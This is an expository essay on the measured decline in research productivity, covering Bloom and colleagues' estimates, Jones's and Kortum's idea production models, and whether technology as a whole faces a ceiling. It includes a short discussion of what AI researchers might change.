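# Declining research productivity and whether technology is nearing a ceiling

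## What research productivity is and why its fall is disputed

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress produced per unit of research effort. Economists calculate it by dividing the growth rate of a technology, or of a whole economy, by the number of researchers working on it. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, and productivity growth in the advanced economies slowed about fifty years ago. Yet *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that American research effort has increased by a factor of 23 since the 1930s. In the standard theory, researchers produce ideas and ideas produce growth, so such an increase should have made growth much faster. Growth did not speed up, so by this measure each researcher adds far less to growth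 now than in the 1930s.

Economists disagree about what the fall in research productivity means. The world may have a finite stock of discoveries that is running down, in which case technology is heading toward a ceiling. Or plenty of discoveries may remain, but people may have become slow and expensive at finding them, in which case machines that search more cheaply could bring back the old pace. Some economists doubt that research has become less productive at all, and think the problem lies in turning its results into economic growth.

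### Counting ideas and researchers

An economy can produce more by using more labour or capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), or by getting more out of what it already has. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it is the usual measure of an economy's technology. Robert Solow first calculated it in the 1950s. According to Crawford's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Solow found that output per worker more than doubled between 1909 and 1949 while capital per worker rose by only about 30%, so most of the gain came from something other than extra capital. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. The remainder includes gains from better business organisation and a better spread of capital between firms, as well as from better technology.

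Researchers are also hard to count, because research budgets pay for equipment as well as people, and wages rise as a country gets richer. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the effective number of researchers. In an invented example, seed companies spend $200 million a year on improving a crop and a skilled worker earns $100,000, so the companies have 2,000 effective researchers. If yields grow by 4% a year, research productivity is 2 percentage points of growth per thousand effective researchers. A generation later, the companies spend $2.4 billion a year, the wage has doubled to $200,000, and yields still grow by 4% a year. There are now 12,000 effective researchers, and research productivity has fallen sixfold, to a third of a point per thousand. Without adjusting for the doubled wage, the fall would look twelvefold.

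The top half of the ratio depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues follow earlier growth theory and define an idea as a proportional improvement, one that raises productivity by a certain percentage. They admit that this is a convenience, and that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, reasonably asks why constant proportional growth should be the benchmark. If a hundred researchers add 10 units of performance to a field every year, growth is 10% when performance stands at 100 but only 1% when it stands at 1,000. Measured this way, research productivity has fallen tenfold, although each researcher contributes as much as before.

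### Why research productivity might fall

According to the exhaustion explanation, research productivity falls because the stock of possible discoveries is finite and running down. Crawford reports that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, calls the mechanism "fishing out", because people catch the easy fish first and each catch from a closed pond makes the next one harder. Galileo made his name with balls rolling down inclined planes and a weak telescope, while physicists today may need the Large Hadron Collider and thousands of colleagues to add something. Fishing out is a weaker claim than exhaustion, because discoveries could come in order of difficulty and never run out, so that research kept getting harder forever. Either way, the difficulty lies in the world, so any researcher, human or not, would face it.

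The search-cost explanation is that ideas have become harder for human researchers to find, which could happen even if the supply of undiscovered ideas were unlimited. The best-known version is in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* by Benjamin Jones (2005), not Bloom's co-author of the same surname. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. People can shorten their education by specialising, but narrow specialists can do less alone and need a team. Jones found evidence for this pattern in data on individual inventors. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), quoted in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*, give a separate reason. They estimate that average researcher ability fell by between 37% and 53% because the research sector grew so much that it had to draw in less able people.

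Other explanations attribute the decline to neither the stock of ideas nor researchers' abilities. One is that the institutions of science are at fault. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, an essay by a neuroscientist, describes researchers who raise their own funds from grants with success rates of around 10%, and whose universities judge them by counting papers and citations. They respond sensibly by choosing safe projects that will yield something publishable before their tenure review. In a Pew survey of scientists that the essay cites, 69% thought that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. These pressures could plausibly slow discovery, but to explain a decline since the 1930s they would need to have grown over that whole period, which a survey of current opinion can't show.

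The case for blaming markets rests on better data. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and separated the step from research to patents from the step from patents to growth. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. After controlling for patents, however, firms' growth declined. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose 50% after 1977, though the ratio varies too much for anyone to be sure it increased. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, tripled per research dollar.

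Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good technology, and cites other studies in which less productive firms gained market share. Fort and colleagues don't go that far. They find an unexplained drag on firms regardless of what they patent, and leave its source open. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, suggests three possible causes: slower diffusion of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower labour force growth that leads to fewer new companies, and politically connected incumbents.

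A defender of Bloom and colleagues could reply that the amount of progress a patent represents can change. Asterisk itself reports that the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen. It takes this as a sign that investors pay less for equally good inventions, but the value would also fall if the average patent now contained a smaller improvement. The breakthrough counts are evidence against the second explanation, to the extent that similarity of wording captures importance.

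Some of the fall could also be an artefact of measurement. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they do not move together. Bloom and colleagues would worry most about an undercount of research in the early years that later data corrected. They also consider duplication: if two laboratories chase the same discovery, doubling the researchers less than doubles the ideas. They respond that productivity still declines if the growth rate of research effort is halved, an adjustment they regard as extreme. Their method partly accounts for differences in talent, since weaker recruits earn less and add less to the count. They concede that the expansion of college education may have distorted the wage they divide by, but report similar results when dividing by GDP per person instead.

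### What tireless AI researchers would change

The explanations imply different outcomes if AI systems that never tire and have all existing knowledge at hand join the search for ideas. If the search-cost explanation is right, progress per unit of research work should jump, because an AI system needs no doctorate and a developer can copy the most capable one as often as the hardware allows. If the exhaustion explanation is right, progress might still speed up because there would be many more researchers, but each unit of work would yield no more than before, and its yield would keep shrinking as fewer ideas remained. If markets or regulation are the bottleneck, ideas would accumulate while growth stayed much the same. EIG expects something like this, and warns that a large increase in AI-generated ideas might not produce a productivity boom.

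Crawford argues that AI researchers could overcome the burden of knowledge because they start out trained, and fishing out "by sheer scale". Scale supplies more effort without making the remaining discoveries easier, and where the stock of discoveries is finite, it uses them up sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly suggests that automation might raise research output by far more than growing difficulty lowers it, but leaves open whether a slowdown in AI research will come first.

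Measured research productivity would be an unreliable guide to which explanation was right, because the effective number of researchers is spending divided by a human wage. An AI system that did a year's research for a tenth of a salary would count as a tenth of a researcher, and research productivity would appear to rise tenfold even if discoveries were as hard to make as before. Distinguishing exhaustion from search costs would require comparing progress with the amount of research work done, regardless of who did it or at what price.

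So far the evidence mostly concerns AI as an assistant to human scientists, so it tests these predictions only weakly. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) summarises a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports from the same study that AI helps less at the laboratory bench. Experiments take time and materials whoever designs them, so speeding up the thinking shortens only part of the search. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a different doubt, that current systems predict well within an existing theory but are not built to replace it. On this view, a system trained on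 nineteenth-century electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them all perfectly and never found radio, which came out of Maxwell's equations.

### One technology's ceiling and the ceiling of technology as a whole

A ceiling is an upper bound on what anyone can attain. A single technology can approach its ceiling while technology as a whole keeps advancing. Steam power gave way to electric power, and the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor followed. Crawford compares a field of ideas to a mine, where any one vein can run out but prospectors find new ones. His examples of new veins are computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first. Falling research productivity in one field is therefore weak evidence about technology as a whole.

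Bloom and colleagues test this objection by considering the extreme case, in which nobody can improve existing products and all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product. If inventing new kinds is as easy as ever, a constant number of researchers should then sustain constant economy-wide growth. The American record does not fit this prediction, because research effort rose enormously and growth did not.

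Economy-wide figures can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on ten products, each of which improves by 2% a year, and later 5,000 researchers work on fifty products, each still improving by 2%. A hundred researchers achieve as much as before, but the totals show five times the effort for the same growth. Because of this possibility, Bloom and colleagues also examined individual technologies and firms, and found research productivity falling in nearly all of them.

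In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines technology broadly, as all the useful information that people pass on through culture, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. On this view, funding decisions affect when and in what order capabilities arrive, but even neglected ones are eventually obtained, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made them easy. In later work, Bostrom uses the term technological maturity for the ceiling on technology as a whole, where a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that the laws of physics allow.

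Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might keep doing research and never develop it. He thinks ordinary difficulty only delays progress, because a goal that divides into feasible steps can be reached given enough time. Difficulty could stop progress permanently only if the goal required something like an enormously complex system, intolerant of error, that nobody could build by trial and error or test part by part. The argument ignores how long progress takes and how much research it requires. If every step takes several times as much research as the one before, a civilization with limited resources could stall far short of technological maturity even though every step is possible.

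A falling return to research also bears on how near technological maturity is and how high it lies. Suppose one field gains 10 units every year without end, while another gains 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Starting from 100, the second field approaches 120 but never passes it. Research productivity falls in both fields, and only the steepness of the fall indicates a ceiling. If productivity falls because the possible improvements are running out, an observer could in principle estimate from the steepness how much is left, and a steep fall would mean that maturity is close and not far above present technology. If it falls because of the effort humans need to search for ideas, the steepness doesn't show how much is left, and maturity could lie far above present technology. Crawford adds a historical reason for caution. He argues that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone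 Age, yet growth sped up because the number of researchers and the quality of their tools grew faster than the difficulty.

### Earlier announcements that discovery was nearly over

People have thought before that the main discoveries had already been made. Noahpinion quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange that there is only one system of the world to establish, meaning Newton's. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity. In 1996 the science writer John Horgan published *The End of Science*, whose subtitle places the present in the twilight of the scientific age. Noahpinion counters such pessimism with a list of recent AI-assisted results in drug discovery, fusion reactor design and quantum computing, many of them announced by the companies that sell the AI. Even if all these results hold up, they don't settle the dispute with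 Horgan, because a better reactor design can come entirely from principles physicists already know.

The economist Robert Gordon argues more narrowly in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the great innovations of 1870 to 1970, such as electricity and the automobile, "could only happen once". Crawford replies that every invention happens only once. That is true, but it doesn't address the part of Gordon's claim that matters, which is whether any innovations of comparable size remain.

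The failure of past announcements that discovery had ended is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it looks. If discovery does have an end, every announcement made before that point will be wrong. A run of mistaken announcements is therefore to be expected whether technology as a whole has no ceiling or has one it has not yet reached.

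## When a model of the search for ideas implies a ceiling

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the current level of technology. Economists can use it to compare how research productivity would fall if technology had a ceiling with how it would fall if discoveries became harder to make but there was no ceiling. The two declines look much the same for most of a technology's history.

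### From Romer's equation to Jones's

The simplest idea production function comes from the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990:

growth rate of A = αS

In this equation, A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is research productivity, which is constant. If a thousand researchers raise technology by 2% a year, they can do so forever, and two thousand would raise it by 4% a year forever. Bloom and colleagues point out that the assumption of constant research productivity appeals to economists who study policy because it implies that a subsidy that permanently adds researchers would permanently raise the growth rate.

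Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this prediction, since growth had not risen with research effort. He modified Romer's model so that research productivity could depend on how far technology had already come:

growth rate of A = αA^(−β)S

Research productivity is now αA^(−β), so each 1% rise in technology, A, lowers it by β%. If β is zero, this reduces to Romer's equation. If β is above zero, growth stays constant only if research effort, S, rises β times as fast as A. With a β of 2, for example, research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. Doubling the number of researchers once speeds up growth for a while, but the effect fades as A rises, leaving technology at a permanently higher level but growing no faster than before. In the long run, growth depends on how fast the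 number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth. According to Jones's *Growth and Ideas* (2004), William Nordhaus derived a result of this kind in 1969 and called it "peculiar".

Growth theorists often write the equation in absolute amounts instead of growth rates. Multiplying both sides by A gives the number of units of technology that researchers add each year:

new units of A per year = αA^φ S, where φ = 1 − β

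If φ is positive, past discoveries make each researcher more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. If φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones scarcer, an effect known as fishing out. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel and each researcher adds the same amount every year, however advanced the field.

Research productivity can fall while φ is still positive. Suppose β and φ are both 0.5, and A rises from 100 to 400. Each researcher now adds twice as many units a year, because the square root of four is two. But the base is four times as large, so each researcher contributes half as much growth as before. Research productivity has halved even though old discoveries still help people make new ones. Fishing out requires β to be above 1, so a fall in research productivity is not enough to show it.

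Even whether β is above or below 1 depends on how technology is measured. If the example measures technology by TFP, and TFP rises as the fourth root of the stock of ideas, the same history has a β of 2 and a φ of −1. An economist who counts ideas would then report standing on shoulders, while one who measures TFP would report fishing out.

### Fishing out without a finite stock

When Jones explains fishing out, he imagines a pond stocked with only 100 fish. The image suggests a finite stock, but the equation doesn't contain one. This can be seen by solving it, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, do. Moving A to the left-hand side and adding up over time gives

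A^β at the end − A^β at the start = αβ × (all the research done in between)

So A^β rises in direct proportion to cumulative research. If research continues, both A^β and A eventually exceed any finite level. This is true for every positive β, including values that make φ strongly negative.

Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before it. Ten doublings make technology about a thousand times better, and the table shows how much research they take in total, as a multiple of the research the first doubling took.

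| β | φ | Cost of each doubling relative to the last | Cost of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 times | 512 | 1,023 |
| 3 | −2 | 8 times | 134 million | 153 million |

With a β of 3, a field might look finished to the people working in it. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, technology would rise only as the cube root of time, so a level reached after a century would take another seven centuries to double. But if research effort grew by 3% a year, technology would grow by 1% a year indefinitely. Progress could still stall for lack of researchers or money, but a larger or cheaper research force would raise that limit.

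### Searching at random

Jones's equation describes the fall in research productivity but doesn't explain it. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) derives the fall from a model of search. Researchers draw production techniques at random from a probability distribution, and the economy uses only the best technique found so far for each product. A draw therefore matters only if it beats every earlier one for that product, and Kortum treats each draw that does so as a patentable breakthrough.

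Suppose researchers have already made n draws. After one more, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the newest is the best is 1/(n + 1). The chance of a breakthrough is therefore one in ten after 9 draws and one in a thousand after 999. This result depends only on how the draws rank, so it holds for any continuous distribution, as long as the draws are independent and the distribution stays the same.

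*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the paper, adds up these chances. A hundred draws produce about five breakthroughs on average, and a million produce only about fourteen. The number of draws therefore has to grow exponentially to keep breakthroughs arriving at a steady rate. Kortum wanted to explain why the number of patents that American inventors obtained had shown little trend since the 1920s, although industry employed far more scientists and engineers.

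Breakthroughs become scarce in exactly the same way whether the distribution of techniques has no upper limit or ends just above the best technique in use, so counting breakthroughs can't reveal a ceiling. Jones (2021) proves a closely related theorem in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and notes that it covers a distribution with a hard upper limit.

Their size can. Three distributions show the difference:

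- In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds some level falls as a power of that level. If the power, or tail exponent, is 2 and the lowest possible draw is 1, one draw in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100.
- In an exponential distribution the tail is much thinner. With a mean of 1, the chance falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit, so very good techniques are possible but extremely rare.
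- In a uniform distribution between 0 and 10, every value in the range is equally likely and nothing above 10 exists.

| Distribution | Expected best of 100 draws | Of 10,000 draws | Of 1,000,000 draws | Average breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, tail exponent 2 | 17.7 | 177 | 1,772 | Doubles the old best |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 | Adds 1 unit |
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 9.90 | 9.999 | 9.99999 | Closes half the remaining gap |

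With Pareto draws and a tail exponent of 2, a hundred times as much research always makes the best technique ten times better. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004) gives the general formula, in which the expected best of N draws is a constant times N raised to the power of one over the tail exponent. The best technique raised to the power of the tail exponent therefore grows in proportion to the number of draws, which is the solution of Jones's equation with β equal to the tail exponent. A β of 3 could simply mean that researchers are drawing from a Pareto distribution with a fairly thin tail.

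The exponential case has no ceiling, yet it behaves a little as if it had one. A hundred times as much research adds 4.6 units, whatever the starting point. If research effort grows exponentially, technology improves by the same absolute amount every year, and its growth rate falls toward zero. Measured β also rises, because it equals 1 + A, which is 6 when A is 5 and 11 when A is 10. Neither a growth rate falling toward zero nor a rising β is enough to prove that a ceiling exists.

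Kortum shows that only a Pareto distribution yields breakthroughs of constant proportional size, which his model needs to reproduce steady growth from a steady flow of patents. This is a reason to choose the distribution, but it is not independent evidence that techniques follow it. Past growth is also little evidence about the part of the tail that nobody has reached. If techniques followed a Pareto distribution up to ten times today's best and then stopped, history so far would look the same as if they never stopped. Jones is also uncomfortable with the Pareto assumption, and instead of Kortum's fixed pool he assumes that ideas combine without limit. He points out that patents and publications have risen sharply, whereas the flow of valuable ideas stays constant in Kortum's model.

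### Putting a ceiling into the equation

The simplest way to add a ceiling is to multiply research productivity by a factor that shrinks to zero as technology approaches it. If M is the ceiling,

growth rate of A = αA^(−β)(1 − A/M)S

When A is a small fraction of M, the new factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect on growth. When A equals M, growth is zero no matter how many researchers there are.

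Suppose technology stands at 10% of its ceiling, so the factor is 0.9. A 1% rise in A lowers the factor to 0.899, a fall of 0.11%. An economist who measured β then would find the true β plus 0.11. At half the ceiling, the factor is 0.5, and a 1% rise in A lowers it to 0.495, a fall of 1%. At 90%, the factor is 0.1, and the same rise lowers it to 0.091, a fall of 9%. In general, the ceiling adds (A/M)/(1 − A/M) to the measured β.

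The right-hand column of the table below shows how much more research a field needs to reach each level than it would without a ceiling, assuming it starts near zero and its underlying β is 1.

| Level reached, as a share of the ceiling | Added to measured β | Research needed, compared with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 9 | 2.6 times |
| 99% | 99 | 4.7 times |

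The sign of a ceiling is therefore a β that rises over time, slowly at first and then very fast. The sign appears late because most of the rise comes in the last doubling. Going from 5% to 10% of the ceiling raises measured β by 0.06, while going from 45% to 90% raises it by more than 8. A field at a tenth of its ceiling has needed only 5% more research than it would have needed without a ceiling, and no research budget on record is accurate enough to show that difference.

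The figures depend on the shape of the distribution near its upper bound. A uniform distribution, for example, adds twice as much to β at every level, or 0.22, 2 and 18 at the first three levels in the table. Some other shape could leave β almost unchanged until technology was nearly at the ceiling, so the warning would come even later. But any smooth approach to a ceiling eventually makes measured β grow without limit, because the remaining improvements shrink to zero while A hardly changes.

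### Duplicated effort and the published estimates

Detecting a rise in β requires measuring β reasonably well, and economists disagree widely about its value. One difficulty is duplicated research, which growth theorists allow for by replacing S with S^λ. When λ is 1 there is no duplication, and when λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields 41% more ideas.

Sequeira and Neves (2018), in their meta-analysis *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, found an average λ of about 0.2 across published estimates, along with some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results. Taken at face value, a λ of 0.2 means that doubling the number of researchers raises the output of ideas by only 15%. Even if discoveries had become no harder to make, the 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s would then have less than doubled the output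 of ideas, and each researcher would contribute about a twelfth as much as before. Halving the growth of research effort, a correction that Bloom and colleagues regarded as extreme, corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

Duplication also changes the β that economists infer. When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio λ/β equals the growth of technology divided by the growth of effort. Suppose effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%, so the ratio is 0.5. With no duplication, λ is 1, β is 2 and φ is −1, which looks like severe fishing out. If λ is 0.2, β is only 0.4 and φ is 0.6, so past discoveries are making researchers more productive. Both cases fit the same data on growth and effort, so steady growth rates alone cannot separate λ from β.

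Direct estimates of φ do not settle the matter. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), a meta-analysis, found an average φ below 1 but close to it, which would make β small. The estimate tends to be lower in studies that cover only rich countries or that measure existing knowledge by something other than the stock of patents. Both conditions apply to most attempts to measure technology at the frontier, so the average probably overstates φ there.

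Other studies imply a much lower φ. Kortum noted in 1994 that, in econometric estimates, 1% more accumulated research generally raised productivity by less than 0.1%. In his model, that implies a β above 10 and a φ below −9. He also noted that with such values, industrial research would account for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth, so the estimates may miss much of its effect. Sampling error cannot explain a range of φ from just under 1 to below −9. The studies measure knowledge differently, and φ depends on the measure.

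The underlying data are also weaker than the equations suggest. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of TFP growth in China from 1978, one of 3.6% a year and one close to zero. The gap is largely due to disagreement about how much China was producing at the start. Research effort can be even harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they couldn't measure all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

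When Erdil and colleagues fit the equation to real data, they often find that no available measure of research effort improves the fit significantly over a model in which effort has no effect. Jones's equation with duplication has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least four observations of A, and a ceiling, M, would add a fourth unknown. In most fields, the record of progress alone is not enough to estimate M unless the field is already close to it.

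### Three tests for a ceiling

One test is to calculate β separately for each period of a field's history. If research productivity halves while the technology doubles, β is 1, and if productivity falls by a factor of eight during the next doubling, β has risen to 3. In the bounded equation, if the underlying β is constant and the measured β changes by less than 1 while technology doubles, the field must be below about 59% of its ceiling.

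A rising β is harder to interpret because at least three things other than a ceiling could cause it. Duplication may worsen as a field gets crowded, researchers may need more and more training before they can contribute, or the techniques may follow a thin-tailed distribution like the exponential, which has no ceiling. Any of these could raise β as much as a field passing half its ceiling would.

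For some technologies, physics or logic sets a limit that doesn't have to be estimated from past growth, which avoids much of this ambiguity. The laws of thermodynamics limit how much heat an engine can convert into work, and no player can do better than perfect play in a game with fixed rules. Once M is known, the formula gives the ceiling's contribution to β. For a field at 20% of its limit, that contribution is 0.25, so if the field's measured β is 5, nearly all of the fall in research productivity has another cause. The result depends on which limit is used, because a particular design often has a lower ceiling than the laws of physics do, and a field can be close to the design's ceiling while remaining far from the physical one.

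In the random-search model, a new kind of searcher, such as a computer program that examines possibilities humans never would, can draw more often or draw from a better part of the distribution. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* allows for the second, since its distributions shift when researchers learn from earlier work. *Innovation as a search process*, an exposition of Kortum's model, works through a version in which researchers learn to aim at techniques better than any they could have thought of before. The worst technique they might draw improves in step with the best one in use, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, as in Romer's equation.

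The effect could be large. With a Pareto tail exponent of 2, a lowest possible draw of 1 and a current best of 10, one draw in a hundred beats the current best. If a new searcher never draws anything below 5, one draw in four does. Breakthroughs become 25 times as frequent, although the set of techniques available to find has not changed. One would expect a jump of this kind if the field had slowed because of the effort people needed to search.

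No such jump can last near a ceiling. At 99% of M, any searcher can add at most about 1%, however fast it works. But a small gain does not by itself show a ceiling. Without a ceiling, ten times as much cumulative research eventually makes technology ten times better if β is 1, but only about 2.2 times better if β is 3. The gain therefore has to be compared with the one expected from the field's earlier β for the amount of research the newcomer did, whatever that research cost.

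If a machine goes well past the best that people had achieved, their best was not the ceiling. If it stalls at the same level, a ceiling is only one possible reason, because a machine that learned from human work may search the same places people did. Stalling there would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling if the searcher had started from different methods.

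## The US economy since the 1930s

The best-known estimate of falling research productivity covers the whole American economy. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Critics have challenged the estimate on several grounds, but a review essay from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds considerable agreement that the data show steady proportional progress has tended to need more and more research. Economists disagree about why, and about how much of the 41-fold fall would remain with better measurement.

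### Calculating the 41-fold fall

Bloom and colleagues measure research output by TFP growth, averaged by decade. From 1950 on, they use the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for private business, adding back the growth that the Bureau credits to research and other intellectual property. For the 1930s and 1940s, they use Gordon's estimates.

The measure of research input starts with what the national accounts call investment in intellectual property products, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Dividing this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college gives the effective number of researchers. The earnings series is extended back into the 1930s using GDP per person. A plain head count gives a similar trend. Crawford's *Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the paper to non-economists, quotes National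 Science Foundation figures of under 200,000 research scientists and engineers in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987. That is growth of between 4% and 5% a year, compared with 4.3% a year for the effective number of researchers.

The 41-fold fall in research productivity is the product of a 23-fold rise in research effort and a slowdown in TFP growth of less than a factor of 2. Even if growth had never slowed, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold, so the fall mostly reflects growth that failed to speed up as effort rose. The long debate over whether American growth has slowed since the 1970s therefore affects only a small part of the finding.

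Research productivity fell by an average of 5.1% a year, or by half about every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the United States would have had to double its research effort every 13 years, but its effort doubled only about every 16 years.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the whole economy, so each 1% rise in TFP increases the research needed for the next 1% by about 3%. Combined with the 41-fold fall in research productivity, this implies that TFP rose about 3.3-fold. The corresponding φ is about −2, which looks like severe fishing out.

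That reading assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues use this assumption as their benchmark, and check in an appendix that their main results hold when λ is 0.75. Repeating the calculation with other values of λ gives the following results.

| λ | Fall in research productivity | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 41-fold | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| 0.75 | 19-fold | 2.4 | −1.4 |
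| 0.5 | 9-fold | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0 |

If λ is 0.2, the average in Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis, the fishing-out effect disappears. Research productivity still falls, but mostly because so many people are doing research at once. Bloom and colleagues reply that an expansion spread over decades should cause less duplication than a sudden one, and that economists have no agreed value for λ. Paul Romer, whose 1990 model assumed constant research productivity, accepted in a 2018 interview that something must offset the growth in researchers. He left open whether it was fishing out or the inefficiency of expanding research quickly.

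### Percentages and units

Bloom and colleagues count ideas as percentage improvements, so their measure would have fallen even if each researcher had kept adding the same number of units of total factor productivity (TFP). US TFP has risen 3.3-fold since the 1930s, so a 1% gain now contains 3.3 times as many units as it did then. Counted in units, research productivity fell less, but still about twelvefold.

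In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues plot the paper's total factor productivity series and find that it has risen by roughly the same amount each year since 1950. They argue that Bloom and colleagues treat this linear series as exponential and then report the mismatch as a decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues reply, in an appendix to the critique, that ideas have no natural unit and that linear growth strengthens their case, because if even linear growth takes exponentially rising effort, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

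The reply is correct about exponential growth but doesn't address Guzey and colleagues' complaint about language. In an article for managers in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, the economists wrote that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find". Their data don't identify such ideas or count how many remain.

### Whether TFP measures technology at all

Guzey and colleagues also object to TFP as a measure of innovation, because its declines would imply that technology went backwards in the US and Italy. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although Italian income per person had doubled.

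They add that TFP misses much of the value of free products. Sales of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counted toward GDP, but Wikipedia, which largely replaced it, adds almost nothing.

These examples are good evidence that TFP over a decade, or in a badly run economy, reflects many things besides technology. They are weaker evidence against a seventy-year trend in a leading economy, because only enormous errors could produce it. For research productivity to have stayed constant, growth would now have to be 23 times as fast as in the 1930s. Crawford quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that this would mean growth of about 50% a year, enough to turn a $30,000 salary in 2000 into $50 million by 2018.

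If true growth in recent decades were double the official figure, research productivity would have fallen about 20-fold instead of 41-fold. But TFP growth has also slowed in manufacturing, where output is easier to count, so uncounted free digital services are unlikely to be the main reason for the slowdown.

### New product lines and the evidence from firms

The quality of TFP matters so much because case studies of individual technologies aren't enough to settle the question. Those by Bloom and colleagues follow existing technologies, such as computer chips and crops. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist doing the same work a century or two ago would have studied mechanical gears and could not have known that transistors were coming. Bloom said in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that progress in any individual area obviously slows, and that the question is whether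 enough new fields appear to offset this. Only economy-wide figures can show whether they do, and those figures depend on TFP.

Data on firms lie somewhere in between, because a firm can move from one product line to another. Bloom and colleagues use Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies, and acknowledge that its data are of lower quality than their case studies. In the working paper, research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the results for about 15,000 companies show the number of researchers rising by 2% to 5% a year while research productivity fell by 9% a year, so the same growth takes 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier.

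If the firms' research productivity fell by 9% a year and their research effort rose by at most 5%, their growth rates must have fallen by at least 4% a year. Over thirty years, that would cut a growth rate by about 70%. In the economy as a whole, by contrast, TFP growth fell by less than half over seventy years.

A likely reason is that firms tend to grow fast when young and more slowly as they mature, so a sample that follows firms over decades will show slowing growth even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. New companies also often introduce new product lines, and a sample of established firms will miss some of their growth. The firm data therefore don't rule out that research productivity is falling in nearly every established company while new companies in new fields make up part of the difference.

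### Most of the fall came before the 1980s

The 41-fold fall in research productivity was uneven. Bloom and colleagues report an 8.0-fold fall between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only a 1.7-fold fall between the 1980s and the 2000s. These figures imply a fall of about 5.1-fold from the 1930s to the 1960s and about 4.7-fold from the 1960s to the 1980s.

| Period | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
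|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1960s | 5.1-fold | 5.4% |
| 1960s to 1980s | 4.7-fold | 7.7% |
| 1980s to 2000s | 1.7-fold | 2.4% |

The 13-year half-life is an average over these very different periods. At the rate of decline since the 1980s, research productivity would take nearly thirty years to halve.

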